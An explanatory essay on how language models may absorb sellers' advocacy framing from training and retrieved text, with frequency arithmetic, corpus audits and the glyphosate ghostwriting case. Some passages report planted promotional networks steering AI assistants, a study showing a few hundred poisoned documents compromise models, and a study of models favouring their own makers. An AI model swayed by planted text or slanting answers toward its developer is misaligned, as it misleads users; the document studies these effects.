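# How language models inherit advocacy framing from interested parties who dominate their training text

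## What it would mean for a model to inherit advocacy

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from training text, mostly web pages, books, papers and code. A good deal of that text comes from interested parties, which are people and organisations who gain, usually in money, if readers accept a certain view. Examples include a mattress company and a blogger who earns a commission on mattresses. On some topics, interested parties have written most of the available text. A model that learns from their text may adopt its emphasis, vocabulary and choice of comparisons, and then present these to users as the consensus view.

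Asking for shopping advice is an everyday example. When asked which phone has the best camera, Google's AI Overview (the generated answer above the search results) replies that an Oppo phone "is widely rated as the best overall camera phone", while ChatGPT names an iPhone as "my pick right now". Both answers are examples from *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study that put 117 product questions written by real users to several AI systems. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Neither ChatGPT nor AI Overviews has ever handled a phone, so "widely rated" and "my pick" are both based only on text that other people wrote.

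Many of those people had something to sell. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly ran 7,392 searches like "best headphones" for a year, up to September 2023. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys. These links appeared on 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's, compared with 2.35% of pages in a general collection of popular web pages. Higher-ranked results had more of them on average. The count covers only nine affiliate networks, so it misses manufacturers praising their products on their own sites.

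### How text reaches an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability in similar contexts, and this process repeats an enormous number of times. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose makers publish its data, puts the pretraining mix at about six trillion tokens, out of nine trillion in the cleaned source text. Most developers publish far less. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* names three broad sources: the public internet, partners who grant access to their material, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide.

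After pretraining, developers shape how the model answers by giving it example answers, rating its attempts and writing principles for it to follow. Much of a model's manner comes from this post-training, such as how much it hedges and whether it recommends one option or lists several. Post-training could weaken a slant the model picked up in pretraining, or strengthen it if the raters like confident sales talk.

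Retrieval is different from both, because the model learns nothing from it. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web, fetches pages and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The user sees only a fraction of these pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted about 37 pages returned and about three cited per question in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to software developers.

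A seller's framing can reach an answer through training or through web search, and the two routes may differ a lot in how much interested text they carry. Bevendorff and colleagues found that only a small portion of the product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but that search engines moved those reviews to the top of their results. A model's pretraining text could therefore contain a smaller share of interested writing than the pages it retrieves when it searches. Strictly speaking, a model inherits advocacy only through training, and an audit that leaves web search on cannot separate the two routes. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) separated them by putting shopping questions to three AI search engines with web search on and off. The engines favoured popular brands even with search off, and turning it on did not remove the preference. At least some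 commercial preferences are therefore in the trained model, although a preference for famous brands need not come from anyone's advocacy.

### Five links

The claim that a model has inherited advocacy on some topic needs five things to be true:

1. Interested parties write much of the text on the topic.
2. That text survives crawling (the automatic collection of web pages) and filtering.
3. Training on it makes its framing more probable in what the model writes.
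4. The source and its motive drop out along the way.
5. The model presents the framing as the general view.

Each can fail while the others hold, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

Who writes most of the text depends on the topic, and probably on how people ask about it. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) sorted AI search engines' citations by the type of site owner. Company-owned sites made up 52% to 68% of citations for questions from users ready to buy, while independent media and review sites made up 59% to 86% for questions from users still weighing their options. Independent here means independent of the maker, so it can include a magazine that earns a commission on every phone it recommends. These figures are also only for citations, while inheritance depends on who wrote the text that developers train on.

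Filtering could remove slanted text before training begins. OpenAI says it screens out sites that aggregate personal data, sites known for spam, illegal or harmful material, and duplicates. These filters ought to catch the crudest affiliate pages and a press release that hundreds of sites copied word for word. A manufacturer's well-written buying guide fits none of these categories, so it would presumably pass the filters.

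Text can also pass filtering and have no effect on the model, because other text outweighs it or because post-training counteracts it. Determining whether the text had an effect requires an experiment that changes the training text and holds everything else fixed. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with Chinese state media.

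OpenAI describes its models as learning from relationships in information, not storing data like a database. On that description, a model keeps no separate record of who made each claim and what they stood to gain. But the wording of a text can still reveal its source, as when a page opens with "here at our factory", and a model might learn to treat such wording with caution. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use the term motivational vigilance for the ability to adjust trust in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives. Researchers can test for this ability by giving a model a claim together with the claimant's motive. Research on disclosure examines whether human readers adjust their trust when told that a source has a conflict of interest.

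A model can take in a sales pitch without repeating it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo tended to play down the praise when summarising Amazon reviews. Audits of deployed chatbots can find slanted answers, but auditors cannot tell from an answer alone which text the slant came from, or whether training text contributed to it.

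### A slanted frame and a false statement

Advocacy framing is a choice of emphasis, vocabulary and comparison that favours an interested party, whether or not any single statement is false. For example, a buying guide might accurately compare eight air purifiers by how much air each cleans per hour, but never mention the price of replacement filters, the option of opening a window, or the possibility that the reader doesn't need a purifier. By contrast, if the guide said that a filter lasts five years when it lasts one, that statement would be false, and anyone who owned the purifier could find out.

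A model could reproduce the guide's framing without making a factual error, so a line-by-line fact-check would not catch it. Framing can also affect how a model judges the text it reads. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on 63,926 Chinese news headlines, found that a headline's framing shifted judgments of how misleading and how severe a story was in four separately developed families of models.

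Inherited advocacy is awkward to measure because a researcher can't detect a frame just by checking each sentence against the facts. The researcher has to compare the model's answer with an answer to the same question from sources without a stake in the issue, and look for what the model's answer left out.

### Planting, paid placement and developers who favour themselves

Three other problems can produce the same sort of answer by different means.

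Some interested parties deliberately plant text to manipulate a model, and a trade called generative engine optimisation now does this for clients. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped one such business in China. The researchers paid a vendor to promote a fictitious company, noted which accounts published the articles, and traced client names from those accounts to others. They found 1,985 accounts and 466,357 apparent promotional articles on three platforms. All nine AI assistants they tested cited the network's articles. These made up between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, depending on how strictly they attributed a page to the network.

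That operation works through retrieval, but planting can also target training, where it may need very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models at every size tested. Inheritance requires a large volume of text, but nobody has to have targeted a model. A mattress company that filled its website with text in 2015, for example, was writing for people who wanted mattresses. The distinction becomes less clear over time, since planted articles stay on the web and a later crawl may well collect them as ordinary training text.

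Paid placement, in which advertisers pay for a position in or beside the answer, is a second related practice. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced the start of advertising in February 2026 and said that it labels ads as sponsored, separates them from the answer and does not let them influence it. By October the programme reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), which also describes an ad selection system that runs separately from the one that writes replies. In a less visible form of paid placement, the model itself promotes the product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations in twelve models, treats this as ordinary persuasion with a commercial client in the debater's place. If OpenAI's separation works as described, it keeps paying advertisers from influencing the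 answer, but it does not remove a slant that the model learned from the same advertisers' web pages years earlier.

The last related case is a developer that trains a model to favour the developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favourably than the other companies. They scored 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, on a scale where 1 means wholly favourable answers about the maker and wholly unfavourable answers about the others. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such tendency. Other evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models, in response to a post tagged with one company or another, how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave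 a probability about 3.2% higher when the tag was its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5's answer did not change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower for Google.

Finke and Casper cannot tell why the four companies' models behave as they do. One of their guesses is that a company might train on its own employees' writing, which is probably more favourable to the company than press coverage is. Any resulting favouritism would be unintended, and it would be inherited advocacy with the developer as the interested party.

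### Why an interested source may be right

A source with a stake in a claim can still be right. The engineers who built a purifier usually know more about its airflow than any reviewer, and for many products the maker's specification is the only careful measurement available. Some of the research on AI and brands also comes from interested parties. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) argues that language models share a preference for model-written prose and show no detectable extra preference for their own. Its author runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands. The paper discloses this, along with the fact that every number can be recomputed from public counts. The author's stake is a good reason to redo the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence of an error.

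Critics can also have stakes. One of the stories in Finke and Casper's experiment concerned OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. Output from DeepSeek's newest model dismissed the allegation as an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor. OpenAI is a competitor, but that doesn't settle whether the allegation is true, and the output pointing out this conflict of interest came from the accused company's own model.

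Wu and colleagues, summarising research on how people learn from one another, note that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal works when some sources are reliable and others are not. A filter that removed every page written with a commercial motive would also remove a lot of knowledge. A model is not necessarily at fault when its answer matches what a seller would like, since the product may be good. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own results, a preference for a well-known brand may sometimes reflect a better product.

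A model that inherits advocacy treats one interested party's repeated claims as independent agreement. If fifty people with no stake test bicycles separately and prefer the same one, their agreement is strong evidence, but fifty articles paid for by one manufacturer are no more evidence than one. Tang and colleagues found what looks like this mistake in Baidu's assistant, Wenxin. Asked to rank road-bike brands, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs, with one brand as king. The phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts on a single platform, and 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The brand is a client of the network, whose accounts had published 1,185 promotional articles naming it since June 2024, though the repetition makes its ranking look like a settled opinion among cyclists.

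## Theory: why volume can look like agreement

Wenxin's road-bike ranking came with 98 references, so its mistake probably came largely from web search. Pretraining can produce the same mistake without search, and some simple arithmetic shows how.

### What the best predictor learns

Take a question about air purifiers that comes up many times in training text. Some writers answer it with a frame that favours the manufacturer, such as how much air each machine cleans. Others also bring up the price of filters, or ask whether the reader needs a purifier. During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the favourable frame comes next in a share p of cases, and the model gives it probability m, the average penalty is

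−p log m − (1 − p) log(1 − m)

This is lowest when m equals p. The model therefore does best when its probabilities match how often each frame appears, whatever the reasons. A model that gave extra probability to the better-supported frame would get a worse score.

The next step is to break the frequency down by source. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the general identity for text with a hidden cause behind it. If the hidden cause is the source, s, the identity becomes:

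p(frame | question) = sum over all s of p(s | question) × p(frame | s)

Here p(s | question) is the share of text on the question that comes from source s, and p(frame | s) is how often that source uses the frame.

In an invented example, suppose that sellers wrote 80 of 100 documents on a question and used the favourable frame in 95% of them. Independent writers wrote the other 20 and used it in 40%. A model that has learned this mixture gives the favourable frame a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 84%. Most of the independent documents avoid the frame, but there are too few of them to lower the probability much.

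The 84% applies when nothing in the prompt hints at who is answering. If the context makes clear that the source is independent, the probability drops to 40%. Most hints are weaker than that. For example, a phrase that is four times as common in independent documents as in sellers' documents would cancel the sellers' four-to-one advantage in volume. The model would then weight the two groups equally, and the probability of the favourable frame would be 67.5%. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes the same procedure for a model that trains only on artificial languages. The best predictor weights each language by how well it explains the text so far, then averages the languages' predictions.

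Real networks can come close to this ideal. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on unlabeled sequences drawn equally from three families of artificial source. After four tokens, the predictions of two four-layer networks were only 0.005 and 0.003 bits worse than those of the ideal predictor. The sources were random processes over 64 symbols, much simpler than sales copy. The experiment shows that transformers can learn a mixture of sources, but not what mixture a commercial model has learned about purifiers.

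The share of answers that use the favourable frame also depends on how the system picks its words. If it samples from the model's probabilities, about 84 of 100 answers will use that frame. If it always picks the most probable frame, all 100 will, and the independent writers' usual frame will disappear.

The 84% is an accurate prediction of what a page on the subject would contain, but it is a mistake to read it as the share of informed people who hold that view.

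### Counting documents that share an origin

The 80 seller documents may share an origin, such as a manufacturer's fact sheet, so an error in one is likely to appear in the others. A standard correction is to calculate how many independent estimates would be as informative as the correlated ones.

Suppose there are n estimates with the same variance v, and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent estimates has variance v/k. Setting these equal and solving for k gives:

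effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Every document counts in full if r is 0, and all of them together count as one if r is 1. With r = 0.9, the 80 seller documents count as about 1.1 opinions, and with r = 0.1, the 20 independent documents count as about 6.9. Weighting the two groups by these figures lowers the favourable frame from 84% to about 48%, so a system that always picked the more probable frame would switch to the other one.

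The result is sensitive to r:

| r among sellers | r among independents | Sellers count as | Independents count as | Favourable frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 48% |

As n grows, the effective number of opinions approaches 1/r and nearly stops rising. If the sellers doubled their output to 160 documents, a model that matches frequencies would use the favourable frame 89% of the time, up from 84%, but the sellers' effective number of opinions would stay at about 1.1.

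The 48% counts the sellers as roughly one honest opinion, but their opinion is slanted, so the figure doesn't estimate the truth. The formula is also meant for noisy estimates of a number, so applying it to frames is questionable. And r measures shared errors, but sources can agree without sharing an error. For example, fifty careful testers may all prefer the same bicycle because it is the best one. One has to know where the documents came from to tell that kind of agreement from shared error.

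Reworded versions of one fact sheet can stay in the training text even after developers remove duplicates. A model may well learn that certain phrases tend to occur together across many pages. This helps it predict similar pages, and the training objective doesn't reward it for counting those pages as one source.

### People also count repeats

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models a human version of this mistake, called persuasion bias, in which people fail to account for repetition in what they hear. In the paper's model, a person's influence on group opinion depends on how well connected the person is, as well as on how accurate. To undo the bias, a listener would have to know who had heard what from whom. A language model in training mostly lacks this information, because many documents don't cite their sources and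 ordinary training text comes with no general record of which page borrowed from which.

The theory also predicts that people's opinions on many different issues will converge to a single left–right scale. *An indirect test of the persuasion bias* (Page, 2020) checked this with a large dataset of French political opinions and found them far from one-dimensional. This is a problem for the theory as an account of politics, but it matters less here, because each copy of a repeated document counts in training whether or not that prediction holds.

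Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this mistake. Their subjects guessed how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The control group saw the independent estimates. The other group saw the 12, plus three reports that each averaged the 12 with one of the other estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knew the rule could double 10.5 and subtract 12 to recover the 9. But a subject who averaged the four visible numbers would get 9.88, because the 12 is counted in all of them.

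Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group. Tripling the payments barely changed this. Subjects differed widely, however. A statistical model with two types of subject put 83% of them in a group with a score of 0.79 and the rest in a group close to 0. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0 even with overlapping reports. The published version of the paper (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) treats complexity as central to explaining the neglect.

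The subjects could correct for the overlap because they knew the averaging rule and could see the repeated number. A model in training usually lacks this kind of information. If fifty buying guides draw on the same fact sheet, the sheet may not be in the training text, and the guides are unlikely to indicate how much of their content comes from it.

Double-counting is a worse problem when an interested party chooses what to repeat, because the errors tend to go in one direction. The repeated estimate in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment was unbiased, so subjects who double-counted it were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. In *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2019) combine bias and double-counting in a model where a biased newspaper tries to win votes for the government, and voters share what they have learned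 without allowing for the overlap.

### Readers who know the motive

A reader who can't trace the copying can still correct for the source's motive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, whose interests may differ. Suppose a seller knows a purifier's quality on a scale from 0 to 100 and always wants buyers to think it is a little higher. If buyers believed exact scores, the seller would inflate them, so sensible buyers don't believe them. A vaguer message, such as "in the upper half", can still be credible. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the messages can be. The buyer learns less than the seller knows, but the seller doesn't fool the buyer on average.

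This works only if the receiver knows what the sender wants and expects the sender to act on it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, point out that people need a mental model of how an adviser behaves to discount the advice properly, and that without one they may ignore a disclosed conflict of interest. Pretraining could supply some of this knowledge, since plenty of text discusses how salespeople behave. But the training penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone makes a good purchase, so it gives the language model no reason to correct a sales page that it is learning to continue. Whether the language model can use such knowledge when someone asks it to judge a claim is a separate question, and researchers have a Bayesian model of vigilance as a benchmark for it.

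In Sobel and Crawford's model, the sender can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an approach in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. The second approach is closer to advocacy framing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied decision makers who depend on verifiable facts from people with a stake in the decision.

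A sceptical enough reader can undo the effect of selective reporting. Suppose a year's filters cost $20, $50 or $90, depending on the purifier. The maker with the $20 filters has good reason to publish the price. A buyer who realises this will take silence to mean $50 or $90, which gives the maker with the $50 filters a reason to publish too. Anyone still silent must be charging $90. For this to work, the buyer has to know that filter costs matter, that makers know their own costs, and that makers want to look cheap.

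Many people don't reason this way. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which some subjects fully corrected for selection, but many stated exactly the belief they would hold if they ignored everything they couldn't see. Pretraining has a similar weakness. The penalty covers only the words in a document, so a missing filter price never counts as an error. A model can learn that filter prices matter from other documents, such as a consumer magazine's review, if the training text contains enough of them.

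Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between sellers isn't generally enough to solve the problem when the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, although it can help if the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Rival purifier makers have opposed interests over which purifier people buy, but they all gain when people buy purifiers. Their combined text therefore probably contains some criticism of each brand and very little criticism of purifiers in general.

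### Where the argument could fail

Besides tallying documents, a language model can often infer from style who wrote a text, and a prompt can shift which writers it imitates. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found that putting Wikipedia's web address before the text made even an ordinary model's output less toxic. The formula already includes these effects as changes in p(s | question). They complicate the 84% figure but don't weaken the reasoning behind it, since a model that recognises a sales page can use that knowledge to write a more convincing one. A prompt can also shift the model towards imitating sellers, because someone who asks which purifier to buy is using the language of pages that sell purifiers.

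Prompts also can't elicit a kind of source that the model never learned. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols in their test sequences, the networks still treated the sequences as if they had the familiar structure. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was still 2.31 bits in one test, close to the theoretical prediction of 2.24. By analogy, asking for an independent view may achieve little on a topic that independent writers have hardly covered.

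*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) is a more serious challenge. In its experiments, a model first learned that statements with one tag were reliable and statements with another were not. When it then trained on new statements, it absorbed those with the reliable tag more fully. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to discount a source. This weakens the result wherever other documents test sellers' claims, for example when owners complain that a "five-year" filter lasted one. But this process treats a source as reliable if its statements help predict other training text, and sellers' claims may do that very well where sellers wrote most of the text.

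This kind of discounting also doesn't seem to be strong by default. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents designed to implant particular facts. Whether the models believed those facts depended much more on the documents' consistency with each other than on their realism. Changing which people and institutions made the claims had little effect, though replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat.

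Accurate claims might also have an advantage because they fit better with everything else the model learns. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a version of this idea by training small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers). When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it got 49%, so being correct gave it no advantage. With four false solutions for every correct one, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. But with one false rule of a different design, the correct solution got 56%, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

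Sellers' text resembles both kinds of error. Rival makers each call their own machine the best, and because these claims conflict, a model may favour them less, as it did the random errors. Claims that all makers share, such as that most homes need a purifier, are consistent with one another and repeated often. If the maths results carry over to ordinary prose, coherence weakens the argument that volume can look like agreement when the claims are about brands, but leaves it mostly intact when they are about the whole product category.

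Post-training is the main reason the formula can fail to predict what a chatbot will write. The proof that a model matches frequencies holds only for the pretraining penalty. Once developers reward answers for other qualities, the proof no longer implies that the favourable frame will appear 84% of the time. If post-training raised the weight on independent writers from 20% to 60%, that figure would fall to 62%. If raters liked confident recommendations, it could rise above 84%. If raters checked only for false statements, it might stay roughly the same, since the favourable frame needn't contain any.

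## Studies of the text: how much comes from parties with a stake

The figure of 80 seller-written documents out of 100 in the purifier example was invented. Researchers have audited several open corpora (published collections of training text), including C4, Dolma and FineWeb, and measured the share of each type of page, such as product pages or news articles. These corpora draw mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many commercial developers also use. The audits don't record what each author stood to gain, so the share of text written by interested parties has to be estimated from the page types.

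### Shares of company and marketing text

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. Product pages made up 11.5% of the text. News and announcements from organisations, which include press releases, made up 3.4%, spam and advertisements 2.2%, and organisations' "about" pages 1.7%. Together these four formats made up 18.8%, about twice the share of news articles.

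The true share of interested text could be lower than that, because the product pages include university course descriptions and the organisations include government agencies and non-profits. It could also be higher, because a blog that earns commission on mattresses would probably be classed as a personal blog, the largest format at 22.9%, and a page titled "10 best mattresses" would count as a listicle.

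Other audits also find a lot of commercial text, though their figures are rougher. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, paid people to label websites by purpose. They estimate that e-commerce sites supply 20% of the tokens in C4, 18% in Dolma and 33% in RefinedWeb. These estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range for C4 of about 2% to 38%. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used HPLT v2, a large English web corpus whose documents are labelled by the kind of language they use. Advertisements and commercial sites account for about 421 billion tokens, slightly more than news at 404 billion. One document can carry several labels, so these figures can't be converted into shares of the corpus.

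Earlier audits of C4 give a different impression. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises them as finding a heavy skew towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. The difference probably comes from looking at the biggest sources. Longpre and colleagues labelled half of the 2,000 largest sites in their corpora as news, but only 5% of a random sample of sites. In the random sample, 71% were the websites of organisations or individuals. A list of the top sources therefore shows mostly newspapers and reference works, while much of the company text sits on millions of small sites further down. (Patents are arguably interested text too, since the applicant gains if others accept the invention as new and useful.)

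Developers often filter cleaned web text again by scoring pages and keeping the best. Wettig and colleagues studied how two popular filters change the mix of pages. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
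| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| *Sum of these four* | *18.8%* | *8.6%* | *5.1%* |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

Both filters cut the four company formats by more than half, so a model trained on filtered text probably sees much less sales copy than the open web contains. But FineWeb-Edu also cut user reviews, from 1.9% to 0.2%. Product pages supplied about six times as much text as user reviews before the filter and about twenty times as much after it. Customers' complaints are one of the few kinds of text that challenge a seller's claims. A filter can therefore reduce advocacy while removing a larger share of the text that opposes it.

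Developers also choose data by how well models trained on it do in standard tests, but this does not reliably favour independent sources. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one kind of text each. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites did badly, and so did the one trained on news, so a developer who followed these scores would have reason to drop journalism as well as advertising. The model trained on opinion writing, which includes reviews, was one of the better ones.

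*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring advocacy framing directly. Idahl and colleagues trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, which they define as commercial influence on a text's objectivity and grade in five steps. They have published labels for more than three billion documents. When they checked 10,000 documents from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC, another large corpus, they found heavy or pure marketing even in the tier that its makers rate "high". Commercial bias was also among the properties that varied most between the six European languages they compared, although all six collections were processed the same way. A single figure for English may therefore be a poor guide to German or Finnish. One weakness of the labels is that Idahl and colleagues checked them against another language model's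 judgments rather than people's.

All of these figures describe whole corpora, but inheritance depends on who wrote the text about a particular question. Company text could make up 9% of a corpus but most of its text on air purifiers. Wettig and colleagues cross-tabulated format against topic, but their 24 topics are as broad as "Home & Hobbies". A researcher who has the interested party's documents can search a corpus for copies, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state-scripted text in the CulturaX corpus. Anyone could also get a rough answer with fairly little effort by combining the published commercial-bias labels with a keyword search for purifiers.

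### Independent publishers withdraw, and shops mostly stay

The mix of training text may also be changing, because many publishers now refuse to supply text for AI training. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in the site's robots.txt file. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these requests.

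Blocking of AI crawlers rose quickly after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, in the summer of 2023. Longpre and colleagues followed 14,000 sites and found that by April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sites came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler, up from 3% a year earlier. They suggested that corpora which respect these requests may shift away from news and forums, towards organisations' websites and online shops. If so, these corpora would contain less independent reporting, while advocacy would remain available to copy.

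Later studies also found that news sites block AI crawlers more often than shopping sites do. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4% of shopping sites among the world's million most visited websites blocked GPTBot, while 34% of outlets in a separate list of 3,668 news outlets did. The figure rose to 55% among outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high on factual reporting. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that a little under 60% of the 500 biggest news sites block AI crawlers, compared with under 10% of top retailers.

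*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable sites but only 9% of misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. A site can also refuse a crawler's requests without mentioning it in the file. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Counting robots.txt files alone therefore makes misinformation sites look more open than they are. The researchers didn't run this test on shops, so the gap between shops and newspapers could also be narrower than it looks.

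It is less clear whether the training text itself has changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the FineWeb releases for 2020 and 2025 and found that the share of tokens from high-factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. This fits the prediction, but the share was already tiny, two releases are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion from such shifts. They also checked whether educational quality had fallen and found that it had risen slightly. They did not measure whether the commercial share rose.

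By a rough calculation, blocking could raise the ratio of product-page text to news text from 1.3 to 1.9. The calculation starts with the cleaned web text that is 11.5% product pages and 9.0% news, then removes 4% of the product pages and 34% of the news. It assumes that all sites are equally large, which they are not, and that developers have no other way to get the news.

Developers can still get text from sites that block crawlers, either from copies made before the block or by buying access. Over 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu comes from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl. The *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*all allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. The imbalance towards interested parties should therefore be worst for recent subjects and for developers who can't afford licences. For a phone that came out last month, the maker's page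 is probably open to every crawler, while a newspaper's review may be open only to the companies that paid for it.

### The glyphosate review

Sorting pages by type identifies text from parties with a stake only if the text is recognizable as theirs. A review of the weedkiller Roundup, published in 2000, looked like independent science for 17 years.

Roundup's active ingredient is glyphosate, and its maker was Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. The review appeared in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* under the names of Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy. It concluded that under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

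In 2017, a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee discussed how to produce a new paper cheaply with outside scientists: "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that the company had handled the Williams, Kroes and Munro paper this way. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reproduces the email. The Williams review thanked Monsanto scientists in its acknowledgements, for "scientific support" among other things, but did not list them as authors.

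Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, then studied how the paper was used after publication. They published their findings in September 2025 as *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* and summarized them for a general audience in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*. The review is among the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of papers that cite it don't mention its origin. Government documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service also cited it without caveats, even after the emails came out. A Canadian Forest Service publication from 2011 used it to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, and described reviews of this kind as among the most credible sources available.

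Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides also cited the review. Several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed the notes. They argued for keeping the paper because it had passed peer review and had not been retracted.

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. The retraction notice went online that November, by which time other papers had cited the review 614 times. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the case, objected mainly that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written it without credit. The notice also criticised the authors for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed, and raised the possibility that the company had paid them without disclosure, IFLScience reported. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that the journal could have acted in 2017, but that nobody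 had raised the matter with the editor.

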